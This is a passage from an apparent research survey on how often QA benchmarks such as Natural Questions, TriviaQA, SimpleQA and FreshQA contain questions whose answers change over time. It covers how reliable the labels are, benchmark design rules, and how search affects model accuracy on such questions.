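Zhang and Choi's SituatedQA dataset has much higher shares of mutable questions, at 36% in its training set, 32% in its development set and 28% in its test set. These shares don't estimate how common mutable questions are in the datasets it draws on, because Zhang and Choi deliberately looked for mutable questions. In early trials, they noticed that Natural Questions items were more often mutable when the answer was in a table on the Wikipedia page than when it was in an ordinary paragraph, so they sampled heavily from the items with table answers. Those items make up 2,911 of the 4,438 training questions, or about two-thirds.

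The labels for each source are more useful, because the sampling doesn't distort the share within a source. They can also answer a question that Zhang and Choi leave open, namely what share of Natural Questions items have answers in tables. If x is that share, and 41.6% of table questions and 11.1% of passage questions are mutable, then the overall figure of 16.5% requires:

41.6x + 11.1(1 − x) = 16.5

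This gives x = 5.4 / 30.5, or about 18%. Table questions would then make up almost half of the mutable questions in NQ-Open but less than a fifth of the dataset.

That estimate counts every "maybe" label as a "no", but Zhang and Choi discarded questions without a yes or no majority. Leaving out the "maybe" labels raises the mutable share to 43.2% for table questions and 13.2% for passage questions, and the same equation then gives a table share of about 11%.

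Leaving out the "maybe" labels seems closer to what Zhang and Choi did than counting them as "no". Applying the source-by-source labels to the 4,438 training questions gives an overall mutable share of 36.3% if "maybe" is left out and 34.0% if it counts as "no", and the published figure is 36%. If they calculated the 16.5% in the same way, 11% is the better estimate of the table share, and table questions make up somewhat under a third of NQ-Open's mutable questions. The calculation is approximate, partly because the published labels are individual votes and the published totals are majority decisions.

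How "maybe" answers are treated matters even more for MS MARCO, where crowdworkers answered "maybe" 26.4% of the time, about twice as often as "yes".

| Source | "Maybe" counts as "no" | "Maybe" left out | "Maybe" counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in a passage | 11.1% | 13.2% | 26.7% |
| Natural Questions, answer in a table | 41.6% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| WebQuestions | 29.9% | 33.3% | 40.3% |
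| TyDi QA, English | 23.5% | 27.4% | 37.6% |
| MS MARCO | 13.6% | 18.5% | 40.0% |

With the "maybe" labels left out, the MS MARCO figure is 18.5%, almost the same as the 18.8% that Lauriola obtained from a language model five years later. Both figures are uncertain, so the close match is partly luck, but the results are at least consistent.

### How reliable the labels are

#### Crowdworkers

Agreement among Zhang and Choi's crowdworkers varied widely by source. Fleiss's kappa was highest for table questions, at 0.69 when the calculation leaves out questions with mostly "maybe" labels. It was 0.64 for TyDi QA, 0.54 for passage questions, 0.46 for WebQuestions and 0.43 for MS MARCO. Zhang and Choi attribute the disagreement to questions that need specialist knowledge and to vague queries, such as how much to trust friends. The estimated share of time-sensitive questions is therefore least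 reliable for MS MARCO and most reliable for table questions.

In the same paper, Zhang and Choi had new crowdworkers relabel 50 questions from the development set and 50 from the test set, with the same instructions. The new workers matched the existing labels on 96% of the development questions and 94% of the test questions. They marked as "mutable" every question that already had that label, and every disagreement was a question that only they marked as mutable. The published precision implies that they marked 18 of the 50 test questions as mutable (36%), compared with 15 (30%) in the existing labels. The sample is tiny, but an uncertainty of several percentage points seems about right even for careful human labels.

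#### The model-labelled counts from 2025

Jiang and colleagues had three people label 150 questions and compared their labels with the language model's. They report that the model had an accuracy of 0.9, recall of 1.0 and F1 of 0.909. Recall and F1 here apply to labels rather than words, so recall is the share of time-sensitive questions that the model found.

These three numbers imply that the sample had 75 time-sensitive questions and 75 stable ones, and that the model wrongly called 15 of the stable ones time-sensitive, a false-positive rate of 20%. Accuracy of 0.9 means 15 mistakes in 150. Perfect recall means the model missed no time-sensitive questions, so all 15 mistakes were false positives. An F1 of 0.909 with perfect recall requires a precision of 0.833, which means 75 correct "time-sensitive" labels alongside the 15 wrong ones.

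A model with that error rate could not have produced the published shares. Suppose a dataset contained no time-sensitive questions at all. The model would still mark 20% of it as time-sensitive, and any real ones would push the figure higher:

measured share = true share + 0.2 × (1 − true share)

All five published shares are below 20%, which should be the minimum measured share. The highest is TruthfulQA's, at 19.58%. For TriviaQA, the model marked only 2.22% of the 11,313 questions (about 251) as time-sensitive, so its false-positive rate there can't have been above roughly 2.3%.

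The stable questions in the check must therefore have been harder than typical ones, perhaps because Jiang and colleagues chose borderline cases. That would be a sensible way to test a labeller, but it leaves the error rate on the actual datasets unknown. They also tried several model settings and kept the most accurate one, apparently judging by the same kind of comparison, which tends to inflate the reported accuracy.

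The perfect recall is more informative, because if the model missed almost no time-sensitive questions, each of the five shares is close to an upper limit under Jiang and colleagues' definition. But a model that misses a few in every hundred could easily get perfect recall on 75 questions, and questions from another dataset might be harder to recognise.

Pletenev and colleagues classified the questions with a smaller model, which they had trained on questions to an AI chat assistant. It scored a weighted F1 of 0.913 on English test questions, which corresponds to roughly one wrong label in eleven. It labeled evergreen questions as mutable twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. The evergreen questions it got wrong include "How long did the shortest war in history last?" and "Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024?"

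The question about the best actor names a year, and its answer is settled. The classifier isn't given today's date, so it can wrongly label such a question as mutable if the year is recent. Some of the 18% of Natural Questions labeled mutable may therefore be questions that only name a time. In datasets with few mutable questions, errors can make up most of the count. On the English test questions, about 6% of labels were evergreen questions wrongly marked as mutable, and TriviaQA's entire mutable share is also 6%.

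The figure of 0.1% for 2WikiMultihopQA can't be right. Pletenev and colleagues took 500 questions from each dataset, so 0.1% would be half a question. They also quote two mutable questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, one about where Karin Stoltenberg's husband works and one about a singer's spouse, and two questions are already 0.4% of 500.

They also report a language model's accuracy on the mutable questions as 0.342 without documents and 0.457 with them. If there were only one mutable question, marked right or wrong, accuracy could only be 0 or 1. The smallest group of questions that can give 0.342 is 38, of which the model would get 13 right. If the accuracies are correct, then, at least 7.6% of the sample was mutable. The 0.1 might be a proportion, meaning 10%, entered by mistake in a column of percentages. But Pletenev and colleagues discount the row, saying it has very few mutable questions,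 so it isn't clear which number is wrong. The row is too unreliable to support any conclusion about 2WikiMultihopQA.

#### Lauriola's labels

Lauriola's labels for time sensitivity matched his language model's on 165 of 200 questions (82.5%). The 17.5% error rate is almost as large as the share of MS MARCO questions that the model labeled mutable, 18.8%. If every error ran in the same direction, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 36%. The uncertainty is surely smaller, since errors in opposite directions cancel out, and mistaking low volatility for high, or the reverse, doesn't change whether a question counts as mutable. Lauriola calls the numbers "directional" and suggests relying more on the differences between datasets than on any single value.

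Lauriola also compared the model's labels with the human labels in SituatedQA, where "original" marks questions whose answers do not depend on time. As printed, the model gave 94.0% of the original questions a dynamic anchor and labelled 96.3% of the remaining ones evergreen, which would be almost complete disagreement. Lauriola presents this as strong agreement, so he presumably swapped the two labels in the sentence. If so, the check supports his method.

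His results for RealtimeQA, a benchmark of questions about current news, raise a further doubt. The model labeled 73.5% of the questions as having a dynamic anchor and 53.9% as evergreen, so at least 27.4% must have both labels. Lauriola treats questions with dynamic anchors as time-sensitive. A few of them do have fixed answers, but too few to account for an overlap of more than a quarter of a news dataset.

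The likely cause is that the model received the question date for each RealtimeQA question. Once the date is known, "this week" means one particular week, and what happened in that week won't change. The MS MARCO queries came without dates, so the same confusion is less likely, and the two labels have similar rates (16.4% of queries have a dynamic anchor and 18.8% are mutable).

### In what sense time-sensitive questions are rare

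Time-specified questions are rare in datasets built from search queries. About 5% of Natural Questions items name a time, and about 4% of MS MARCO queries refer to one explicitly or implicitly. Questions that also require temporal reasoning must be rarer. Chen and colleagues built TimeQA with this shortage in mind, and later counts are consistent with their view. It is less certain that SQuAD and TriviaQA lack time-specified questions, because nobody has published a count that separates those in which the time matters from those in which it doesn't.

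Mutable questions aren't rare. They make up 16% to 18% of Natural Questions in counts based on short-answer questions, and the best estimates for MS MARCO are similar. In WebQuestions and the English part of TyDi QA, the share is roughly a quarter to a third. It is between 11% and 20% in BoolQ, SelfAware and TruthfulQA, according to one language model's labels. In SQuAD, HotpotQA and MuSiQue it is between 10% and 17%, according to one classifier's labels, and each of those figures is based on only 500 questions.

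TriviaQA is the clear exception among the larger datasets, at 2.22% in one count and 6% in the other. The two figures differ by more than chance would explain, but in both counts TriviaQA is well below Natural Questions. Much of the variation between datasets comes from how their builders collected the questions.

Even in datasets with many mutable questions, few have answers that change quickly. In Lauriola's sample of MS MARCO, 1.3% of queries have live answers and 1.5% have highly volatile ones, while 15.8% have answers that change only occasionally. For 90.9% of the queries, the current answer has been correct for more than a year. Most mutable questions in such a dataset are therefore more like "Who is the US president?" than "What is the price of Bitcoin?"

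Few questions in Natural Questions and MS MARCO state a year, so it is reasonable to call these datasets "non-temporal" in a study of whether a system can find documents about a stated year. The label is wrong if it means that the correct answers stay the same over time.

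## Why standard datasets hold few time-sensitive questions

Natural Questions, built from search queries, has a larger share of questions whose answers change over time than TriviaQA, built from quizzes. Such differences in source explain much of the variation between datasets. The rest arose after collection. Annotators discarded some questions, and since 2023 several well-known benchmarks have excluded all questions with changing answers.

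### Questions from passages, quizzes and databases

SQuAD's crowdworkers had about four minutes to write their questions on each paragraph, so any reference to time in a question tended to come from the paragraph. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?", which a worker wrote from a sentence that begins "Current faculty include" and names David Bevington. Workers were instructed to avoid the paragraph's wording, and this one changed "current" to "currently". A reader with the passage can match the two words without knowing today's date.

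Writing from a passage removes the need for temporal reasoning, but it doesn't make the answer permanent. Bevington died in 2019, so the gold answer is correct only relative to the passage. (Without the passage, a reader couldn't even tell which university the question is about.)

The workers also had little reason to name a time. One SQuAD passage reports that the number of skilled workers grew during the high school education movement "from 1910 – 1940". The question about the movement's effect omits the dates, since the passage describes only one such movement. A question needs a year when the text gives different answers for different years, as a list of LeBron James's teams does, but a single paragraph of prose seldom gives more than one answer. Such lists are often in tables, which Rajpurkar and colleagues removed from the articles before workers saw them. Removing the tables may have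 kept many mutable questions out of SQuAD, since Zhang and Choi found that Natural Questions items with answers in tables were more often mutable.

Dates in SQuAD often appear as answers, and they make up 8.9% of all answers. A question such as "When did the museum open?" is about time but is not time-sensitive, because its answer never changes and it mentions no time that could be replaced with another.

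Quiz questions tend to be about settled facts, presumably because their writers want to reuse them without checking the answers again. Among the exceptions in TriviaQA, Pletenev and colleagues list "What is the name of the current Attorney General for England and Wales?", with Dominic Grieve as the gold answer, and "Who is fifth in line to the throne?", with Princess Beatrice. Grieve left office in 2014, and Beatrice moved down the line in 2013, when Prince George was born. Both answers were already wrong when TriviaQA appeared in 2017, because its builders had taken them from quiz websites along with the questions.

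A program that generates questions from a database can use only the relations stored in it. Some of these, such as birthplace, never change, while others, such as spouse or employer, can. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe generating questions this way for one part of FACTS, a set of factuality benchmarks from Google. They combined common queries on Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts, with one another and with functions such as the maximum. One question asks which film by the writer who created *The Sopranos* came out first. The answer, *Grave of the Vampire*, will never change. The answer to a question about the same writer's latest film would have changed in 2021, when *The Many Saints of Newark* came out, and could change again.

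Rewriting a question can also add a relation that changes over time. To make some questions harder, Cheng and colleagues replaced a name with a description, so a question about John Lennon's birthplace might become one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. Ono has had three husbands, the first of whom was born in Kobe, so the answer to the harder question depends on the date. Most people would still think of Lennon, but dataset builders can't always tell which relations are fixed. Pletenev and colleagues criticise an earlier dataset, MuLan, for treating many relations as fixed when some, such as a city's sister cities, can change.

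### What annotators reject

Many of the queries collected for Natural Questions got no answer, and NQ-Open kept only those with a short answer. Mutable questions, whose answers change over time, can pass this filter because annotators don't find them ambiguous and give the answer that is current when they are working. Zhang and Choi found that such questions are "abundant" in existing datasets.

Standard datasets hold far fewer questions that depend on place. "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" has one answer in Tokyo and another in Shanghai, and annotators often rejected questions like it because they had no shared assumption about where the asker was. So few remained that Zhang and Choi had to make their own by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions.

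The difference probably arises because annotators work at about the same time but in different places. People who label a dataset over the same few weeks all take "now" to mean the same thing, so they agree and the question passes. Agreement checks can't detect that the same people would give a different answer three years later.

Having a second person answer a question can reveal that it leaves a past period open. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. After finishing it, they had another person answer 1,000 of the questions and found real faults in 2.8% of them. One faulty question concerned John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Two people can find different years, and their disagreement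 exposes the problem. Two people asked who holds an office today would agree, so this check would not reveal that the answer depends on the date.

Limiting answers to Wikipedia pages, as Natural Questions did for its annotators, also removes questions, mainly those whose answers change quickly. An encyclopedia records who won last year's championship but not this afternoon's Bitcoin price, so a question about the price gets no answer and drops out. When Zhang and Choi collected the two most recent answers to NQ-Open questions whose answers change over time, they found that many of the earlier answers had lasted for about a year.

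### Rules against answers that change

SimpleQA's builders did not rely on agreement alone. Their rule is "Reference answers should not change over time", and they enforced it in several steps:

- The people writing the questions had to add detail until the answer was fixed. They could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, for example, but they could ask who it is "in Season 13".
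- ChatGPT screened the questions, and the builders sent back any that it judged to have changing answers.
- A second person answered each question independently and said whether the answer would stay the same. If not, Wei and colleagues removed the question.

This rule excludes questions whose answers change over time, but not questions that specify a time. It probably increases the number of such time-specified questions, since naming a time is an easy way to fix an answer. One of the four sample questions in the SimpleQA paper is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" But few of SimpleQA's questions seem to need temporal reasoning. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the benchmark to a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, and an automatic classifier marked only 3.7% of these as needing reasoning of any kind, such as working out the gap between two dates.

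Wei and colleagues also disallowed questions that "tacked on" the words "as of 2023", because these would make the dataset somewhat contrived. Zhang and Choi had used such a phrase to turn mutable questions into time-specified ones. SimpleQA's writers instead needed a time that someone might naturally mention, such as a television season or the year of an award, and such times are more common in some topics than others.

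Asking for a date is even easier, and 32.8% of SimpleQA's answers are dates. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They blame the question writers' incentives, but SimpleQA's rules may have contributed too, because a founding date never changes and models rarely get it right.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) had already set a similar rule for the 466 questions in *GAIA*, which test AI assistants equipped with tools such as a web browser. They told annotators to "make sure the answer to your question does not change with time", and to consider whether the source might disappear. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they accepted "as of". One sample question asks which member of a certain group of NASA astronauts had spent the least time in space "As of August 2023". The phrase is unnecessary because the answer, Ed White, died in 1967 and nobody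 in his group has flown since 1983. Mialon and colleagues concede that some of their questions seem unnatural because they contain so many details.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions, most of them from academic experts. Its submission criteria call for questions that are "precise, unambiguous, solvable, and non-searchable" and don't mention answers that change. The ban on searchable questions still keeps out many whose answers change, such as who holds an office, because anyone can look them up. But a few may get through. One sample question asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Psalms according to "the latest research" on a medieval tradition of pronouncing Biblical Hebrew, and newer research could change the answer.

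Two of the FACTS benchmarks, by Cheng and colleagues, exclude questions whose answers can change over time. One of them, FACTS Parametric, tests what models know without looking anything up. Its facts must be static or "explicitly time-anchored", as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" Yet one of its published examples asks for the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares and gives 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, an answer that another fight would make wrong.

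FACTS Search, which tests models that can search the web, includes a question only if three people all judged its answer unlikely to change in the next five years. This five-year limit is a time window in Lauriola's sense. It is an odd restriction for a test of searching, because a recent change is one of the best reasons to search. Cheng and colleagues explain that models have different training cutoffs, so they couldn't guarantee that a recent fact would be missing from every model's training data. Instead, they used obscure subjects and questions that combine several facts.

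| Benchmark | Year | Rule about time | How the builders checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 2023 | The answer must not change, and the source should last | Two more annotators answered each question |
| SimpleQA | 2024 | The answer must not change, and "as of 2023" is not allowed | ChatGPT screened the questions, then a second person judged each one |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | None among the submission criteria, but the question must not be searchable | Expert reviewers |
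| FACTS Parametric | 2025 | The fact must be static, or the question must name its time | Language models filtered the questions, then three annotators checked each one |
| FACTS Search | 2025 | The answer must be unlikely to change within five years | Three people had to agree |

### The case for leaving them out

Fixed answers make scores from different years comparable. In 2024, Wei and colleagues tested eight models on SimpleQA, and the best had an F-score of 44.8. The F-score combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempted. In 2025, Haas and colleagues reported 55.1 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 4,326 questions. The gold answers hadn't changed, so the gain is good evidence that the newer model knows more. If the answers to a fifth of the questions changed over time, the comparison would have depended partly on which model's training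 data was closer in date to the gold answers.

Leaving out mutable questions also makes wrong answers easier to interpret. Wei and colleagues wanted SimpleQA to test whether models "know what they know", but a model that gets a mutable question wrong may never have known the fact, or may have learned an answer that was correct at the time. Mutable questions would also have made it harder to tell which questions were difficult. SimpleQA's writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. A question whose answer had changed the month before would easily have met this condition, even if the models knew the old answer well.

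Answers are also easy to grade when the gold answers are short and permanent. SimpleQA uses a language model as the grader, and Wei and colleagues disagreed with only two of the 300 grades they checked.

When a question's answer can change, someone has to keep checking it. GAIA's figures give a rough idea of how long that takes. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took two hours of annotators' time, or about 930 hours for the whole benchmark. People typically need 6 to 17 minutes to answer a question, depending on its difficulty. If GAIA's answers could change and one person rechecked all of them every month, this would take about 560 to 1,580 hours a year, possibly more than building the benchmark did.

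Pletenev and colleagues recommend filtering mutable questions out of existing datasets or keeping benchmark answers up to date, which they describe as costly. They suggest filtering with their classifier, which would save a lot of manual work. But the classifier makes mistakes, so the filtered dataset would still contain some mutable questions and would lose some evergreen ones.

A benchmark with fixed answers still needs maintenance if a system has to find the evidence online. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, describes this problem for BrowseComp, a set of questions that agents answer by searching the web. Pages change, move or disappear, so agents tested a year apart don't have the same evidence. A later version, BrowseComp-Plus, uses saved copies instead of the live web, but its builders classed some tasks as unverifiable or unsolvable because the original pages had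 expired or were inaccessible. UniACE's developers then used web-browsing agents to try to recover those tasks.

Mialon and colleagues expect GAIA to decay in a similar way and suggest replacing broken questions every year. They write, "Static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making". The five-year window for FACTS Search may also be too short, since researchers were still testing systems on HotpotQA eight years after its release.

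### What people ask

Questions in these benchmarks are worded more specifically than the ones people ask an assistant. Mialon and colleagues point out that a real user would leave out many of the details that give a GAIA question a single answer. Someone watching *Grey's Anatomy* is likely to ask who Meredith's partner is without naming a season. Benchmark builders who start with users' questions may therefore have to reword or discard those whose answers change. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, began FACTS Parametric with questions that reflected the interests of many users, but then chose the least frequent topics and removed questions whose answers change, so the finished benchmark can't show how often users ask time-sensitive questions.

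Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where the answers to roughly 16% to 19% of questions can change, are better evidence because their questions come from search engine users and their builders had no rule against such questions. The share may well have been higher among all the questions people typed into Google, because questions that Wikipedia couldn't answer dropped out of Natural Questions. Neither dataset is good evidence about searches that aren't questions, such as a search for a team's name by someone who wants last night's score.

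The share of time-sensitive questions may be much higher among those people ask AI assistants. Pletenev and colleagues collected factual questions that people had asked an assistant during internal testing, and found that most were mutable, meaning their answers can change. To balance the dataset, they added 1,449 evergreen questions written by a language model. The finished dataset has 4,757 questions, about 3,300 of them from users.

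Pletenev and colleagues don't give the exact share of users' questions that were mutable. They state that most were, but an appendix seems to contradict this by describing most questions as evergreen. Both statements can be true if the appendix refers to the finished dataset, which includes evergreen questions written by a language model. In that case, between 50% and 72% of the users' questions were mutable, since a higher share would have left evergreen questions in the minority even in the finished dataset. This range is rough because, according to another appendix, the language model also wrote some mutable questions.

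This share is much higher than the 18% for Natural Questions, and different definitions don't explain the gap, because the classifier behind the 18% figure learned from these same labels. The classifier also tends to over-label questions as mutable. Part of the gap may exist because the people asking were testing an unreleased product, apparently in Russian, and testers may ask about current events to see whether an assistant can keep up. Pletenev and colleagues also selected the questions for variety and kept only factual ones, which leaves out requests such as drafting an email. Their result is therefore good evidence that people ask assistants many mutable questions, but poor evidence of the exact share among the general public.

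## What a test with few time-sensitive questions cannot show

Fewer than one in five questions in Natural Questions have changing answers, and in TriviaQA it may be one in fifty. People who tried out an AI assistant seem to have asked far more of them. Zhang and Choi complain that the usual way of testing does not measure how well a system copes when it has to answer at a new date. Their complaint can be spelled out as an argument in four steps:

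- A standard test contains few time-sensitive questions.
- Systems do worse on those questions than on the others.
- Researchers usually report one average, and a handful of questions can't move it far.
- The score therefore overstates how useful a system is to people whose questions have changing answers.

Published counts support the claim that time-sensitive questions are few, and the claim about averages follows from arithmetic. Whether systems do worse on these questions has to be measured, and the results depend a good deal on how well the system can search.

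### How little the average moves

Let p be the share of test questions that are time-sensitive. Then:

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on the rest + p × accuracy on time-sensitive questions

If "gap" means the difference between the two accuracies, this is the same as:

overall accuracy = accuracy on the rest − p × gap

Suppose a system answers 80% of evergreen questions correctly but only 65% of mutable ones. On NQ-Open, where 16.5% of questions are mutable, its overall score is 77.5%, which is 2.5 points below its evergreen score. On TriviaQA, where 2.2% are mutable, it scores 79.7%, only 0.3 points below. A reader could not infer the system's 65% accuracy on mutable questions from that overall score. Even a system that got every mutable question wrong would still score 78.2% on TriviaQA.

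The same arithmetic affects rankings. On NQ-Open, a system that scores 15 points lower than its rival on mutable questions ties if it scores 3 points higher on the rest. On TriviaQA, a lead of a third of a point on the rest is enough. A developer who wants to top a TriviaQA ranking therefore has almost no reason to work on questions whose answers change.

Researchers could report the two accuracies separately, but they need enough questions to do so. About 5% of NQ-Open questions contain a year. A researcher who tests on a random sample of 500, as the *STEPER* experiments did for other datasets, would have about 25 such questions. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n questions is:

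√(a × (1 − a) / n)

If accuracy is 50% on 25 questions, the standard error is 10 points, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Even if there were no real gap, chance would produce a measured gap of 15 points or more, in either direction, about one time in seven.

Larger samples fix this. The full NQ-Open test set should contain nearly 600 mutable questions, which brings the standard error down to about 2 points, but someone has to identify those questions first.

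### How much worse systems do

In an early experiment on this, Zhang and Choi took mutable questions from NQ-Open and collected the answers that were correct in February 2021. They called 267 questions stable because the answer had not changed since 2018, about when Google's annotators recorded the original answers. They called the other 209, whose answers had changed, updated. They tested a retrieval-based system, DPR, and a closed-book model, BART, both trained on the old answers. The table gives the percentage correct by exact match, where fine-tuning means further training on questions with newer answers.

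| System | Source of its knowledge | Stable | Updated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-based | Wikipedia, December 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| Retrieval-based | Wikipedia, February 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 15.1 |
| Retrieval-based, fine-tuned | Wikipedia, February 2021 | 28.1 | 17.2 | 10.9 |
| Closed-book | Text up to February 2019 | 28.8 | 5.3 | 23.5 |
| Closed-book, fine-tuned | Text up to February 2019 | 28.1 | 6.7 | 21.4 |

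Switching to a newer Wikipedia added only 4.3 points on the updated questions, and fine-tuning added another 5.7, although many researchers had assumed that newer documents would keep a retrieval-based system up to date. The newer Wikipedia probably helped so little because the part of the system that picks the answer had learned from old answers which names to expect. The groups are small, so the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points, but it is too large to be chance.

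That gap differs slightly from the one in the formula, because both groups consist of mutable questions. On 400 evergreen questions, the same system with the same 2021 Wikipedia scored 44.2%, against about 20% for the stable and updated questions together. This 24-point gap would lower an NQ-Open average by 4 points. Mutable questions were apparently harder for this system even when their answers had stayed the same, possibly because many of them have answers in tables.

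These are weak systems by present standards. Lauriola tested three newer open models on a sample of 1,000 questions from RealtimeQA, the news benchmark. The models could not search and chose from four possible answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. He then split the results by the categories in his taxonomy.

| Category | Questions | Qwen3-32B | Mistral 14B | Mistral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
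| All questions | 1,000 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 42.6 |
| No time anchor | 96 | 74.0 | 61.5 | 57.3 |
| Dynamic anchor ("this week") | 732 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 40.7 |
| Explicit anchor (a stated date) | 80 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 43.8 |
| Must find the date of a named event | 99 | 58.6 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Temporal arithmetic | 39 | 46.2 | 48.7 | 23.1 |

Qwen3-32B's overall score equals its score on questions with a dynamic anchor, since these make up almost three-quarters of the sample. Its 74.0% on questions with no anchor has little effect on the average. In a dataset built from ordinary searches, the proportions are reversed. If Qwen3-32B kept its accuracy on each type of anchor but the types came in the proportions Lauriola found in MS MARCO, its overall score would be about 70.7%. This shows that the mix of questions alone can move a score by more than ten points, though it doesn't predict the model's score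 on MS MARCO, where the questions are quite different.

Some categories have too few questions to support firm conclusions. The standard error for Qwen3-32B on 39 arithmetic questions is 8 points, and the smallest model's 23.1% is 9 right answers out of 39, which is what guessing would give. All three models scored exactly 60% on questions whose answers had become correct between a month and a year earlier, which Lauriola takes to mean that model size makes no difference there. There were only 20 such questions, so the tie could easily be luck.

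The table also has some evidence about time-specified questions. Qwen3-32B scored 23 points lower on questions with a stated date than on questions without one, a gap of about three standard errors. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (Wallat, Jatowt and Anand, 2024) examined the same weakness in older models. Asked which film won seven Oscars in 1994, one of them answered *Forrest Gump*, whose Oscars came in 1995, instead of *Schindler's List*. The best model got 75.6% on questions about major events but 30.5% on questions about minor news from 1987 to 2007. The paper had no matching questions without dates, though, so it's hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the dates and how much from the obscurity of the events.

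Larger models show the gap as well when they can't search. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, tested several on FreshQA, a benchmark of 600 questions whose builders revise the answers as the facts change. Without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 72.2% overall but 47.4% on the 154 questions whose answers typically change within a year. The formula can be run backwards to find its accuracy on the other 446:

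(72.2 − 0.257 × 47.4) / 0.743 = 80.8

The gap is therefore 33 points for GPT-5.2 and 37 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If only 2.2% of FreshQA's questions had been fast-changing, GPT-5.2 would have scored 80.0% overall, and the gap would have lowered its score by less than a point.

### Old documents and old answers

Adding more questions whose answers change over time wouldn't be enough to repair a test whose documents and gold answers are never updated. DPR scores 41.5% on NQ-Open in the standard set-up, which pairs a 2018 Wikipedia snapshot with gold answers of about the same age. It would score the same in ten years, despite its outdated knowledge, because neither the documents nor the answers would have changed. When Zhang and Choi tested the system with the 2018 Wikipedia and 2021 answers, it got only 7.2% of the updated questions right.

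In a frozen test, accuracy on mutable questions measures how often a system gives the answer that was correct when the test was made. A test made up entirely of mutable questions would have the same fault. A system that never updates would lose no marks for being out of date, while a system whose documents are refreshed every day would gain none and would lose marks wherever the current answer differs from the recorded one.

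Having few time-sensitive questions matters when people use a score on old questions to judge a system that is supposed to look things up. It is not a defect in a reading test such as SQuAD, where the passage determines the answer.

Old questions are also a poor test of whether a search tool works because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, a model may remember the answers. They cite scores of 82.9% on TriviaQA and 62.5% on SimpleQA for models with no internet access. The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam is not much better for this purpose, since turning search on raised GPT-5's score only from 24.8% to 30.7%.

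One benchmark avoids the problem by using questions about very recent news. The best model without search correctly answered 21.5% of 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. Some of those correct answers were good guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, GPT-5.2 and other models named the CIA, apparently because of its history of covert operations abroad.

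With search, the scores on those 200 questions ranged from 11% to 90%, and the choice of search tool mattered as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with a search program that the researchers had written and 40% with the search service that its developer, Anthropic, sells. GPT-5.2 went the other way, from 74% to 90%. The researchers couldn't control how many searches the commercial services made, so this is not a clean comparison of the tools. But differences of 16 and 42 points are exactly what a buyer would want to know about, and a test whose answers the model already remembers would probably reveal little of them. (The news questions themselves have settled answers. They test whether a system can find recent facts, not whether it notices that an old fact has changed.)

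### Whether web search closes the gap

One reply is that this problem only affects models with no search or poor search, because a modern assistant looks up whatever might have changed. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It collects 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as football transfers, company results and new warnings on drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% of questions about these facts correctly without search and 93.5% with live web search, excluding questions it declined to answer. On control questions about facts that had not changed, models with search scored between 97% and 100%. That leaves a gap of 3.5 to 6.5 points between changed and unchanged facts, which would lower the average score on NQ-Open by at most one point.

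On 8 August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. The researchers also gave seven model configurations the same saved search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had read only the short extracts in the results list, and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened.

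A further test suggests that this result comes from the reading itself, and not just from models skipping the reading on awkward questions. For 50 athletes who had changed clubs, Google's gemma-4-31b accepted a false claim about the old club 14 times when it had to find the right page in the results, and never when the page was already in the prompt.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports a larger gap. The current version of its experiments dates from August 2026. They use 783 questions that name a past time, so their answers are settled, and 288 present-tense questions, such as who currently runs a company, whose answers changed after the models' training cutoffs. Each model could use its built-in search at most twice. Kale then repeated the present-tense questions with a separate program that searched Google.

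| Model | Settled answers, built-in search | Changed answers, built-in search | Changed answers, Google program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.7 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.7 | 60.8 | 85.3 |

With built-in search, the gap is 14 to 21 points. Kale warns that the two sets serve different purposes and aren't directly comparable, so these figures are rough. The last column shows that when a different program did the searching, the same models did at least as well on changed answers as on settled ones, so the questions were not too hard. Kale traces most of the failures to badly worded searches and poor choice of sources.

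Luna did much better than GPT-5. The limit of two searches probably explains little of the difference, because Luna averaged only 1.58 searches. Luna is a newer model, and Kale's exact-match marking is stricter, so either could account for part of the difference.

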